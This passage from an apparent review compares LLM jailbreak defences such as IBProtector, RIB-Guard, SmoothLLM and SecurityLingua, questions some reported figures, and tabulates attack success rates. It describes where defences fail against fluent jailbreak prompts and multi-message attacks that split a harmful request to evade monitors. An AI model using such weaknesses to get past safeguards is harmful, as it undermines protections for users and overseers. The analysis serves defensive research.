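The improvement on GPT-4, the setting the method was designed for, is small. PAIR's success rate fell by 4.8 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points with 120 prompts per condition. RIB-Guard's 3.8-point lead over IBProtector on LLaMA-2 is also within sampling error. Cai and colleagues list IBProtector as inapplicable to GPT-4 because its training needs gradients, but they could have used an extractor trained on another model, as Liu and colleagues did.

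Some of the figures are doubtful. A success rate of 0.4% is less than one prompt in 120, so it must be either an error or an average over runs that the paper does not describe. The GPT-4 rating for RIB-Guard under GCG is 0.944, below the minimum of the 1-to-5 scale in the IBProtector paper.

A bigger problem is that the two papers report different results for IBProtector on unfamiliar attacks. Cai and colleagues report attack success rates of 7.0% for IBProtector and 3.8% for RIB-Guard on LLaMA-2, while Liu and colleagues report 0.7% for IBProtector. Both papers give IBProtector the same harm score, 0.608, which suggests that one of the percentages has a misplaced decimal point. If 0.7% is correct, IBProtector did better than RIB-Guard.

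The bottleneck contributes little in the ablation. Removing the compression penalty and the continuity term raises PAIR's success rate on LLaMA-2 from 12.9% to 15.4%, compared with 67.5% with no defence, so about 95% of the reduction remains, although the extractor then keeps 71% of the tokens instead of 43%. Removing the safety head raises the rate to 16.8%, almost the same as IBProtector's 16.7%. These differences are also small for a test of this size.

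### Harmful requests with nothing to remove

Both methods depend on the chatbot to refuse once it receives the bare request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better-aligned chatbot benefits more. RIB-Guard's safety head reduces this dependence during training, but the head doesn't block anything in use.

Masking also can't help much when the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six other defences on 100 jailbreak prompts written in fluent, ordinary language, with no separate string to cut out. Without a defence, four of their six chatbots refused every prompt. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on the other two chatbots, and the average over all six.

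| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38.0 | 49.0 | 15.2 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20.0 | 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36.0 | 28.0 | 10.7 |

The choice of chatbot affected the attack success rate far more than the choice of defence, and some defences made Phi-4 less safe. Of these defences, self-denoised smoothing is the most similar to IBProtector. It masks 30% of the tokens and has the chatbot fill the gaps, which halved the attack success rate on Granite but raised it on Phi-4. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks whether the remainder is harmful. Its results were identical whether it deleted up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt.

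These defences delete or alter text by fixed or random rules, so a trained extractor might do better. PAIR's prompts are fluent too, and IBProtector stopped most of them. But 17% to 19% of PAIR attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 2% of GCG attacks, as one would expect if fluent framing is harder to separate from the request than an added string.

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages that look harmless individually. Pratap and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average in four-message conversations protected by a monitor. One chatbot that had refused all 100 single prompts complied 75.7% of the time. An extractor that reads one message at a time would find nothing to remove. Cai and colleagues exclude these attacks from RIB-Guard's scope.

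### Harmless prompts that lose their meaning

Dropping half the words of a trivia question often leaves enough to answer it, but a long prompt may depend on a single word. If a user asks for a summary that does not mention a client's name, losing "not" reverses the instruction. Cai and colleagues note that deciding on each token independently may miss negation and links between distant words. In one of their own examples, where the loss is smaller, the question asks for Australia's capital and why people often confuse it with Sydney, and the shortened version drops "and why is it often". A reply that only named Canberra would probably count as an answer because it would contain no refusal phrase.

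Neither paper tests long harmless prompts such as contracts or computer code, and IBProtector's extractor reads at most 400 tokens. Checking whether answers are correct can reveal losses that searching for refusal phrases misses. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothLLM lowered GPT-4's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning from 69.7 to 58.0. A trained extractor should do less damage than SmoothLLM's random changes, and the same tests would measure how much it does.

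SecurityLingua avoids the problem by leaving the prompt intact. A small model picks out the words that express what the user wants, and the method adds them to the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The small model learns from about 221,000 prompts labeled to show which words to keep, without an information bottleneck loss. Across three chatbots and four attacks, SecurityLingua reduced the attacks' average success rate from 35% to 1%, and GPT-4's average score on the four tests rose slightly, to 72.0. The method still relies on the chatbot to refuse a harmful request once the added words make it clear.
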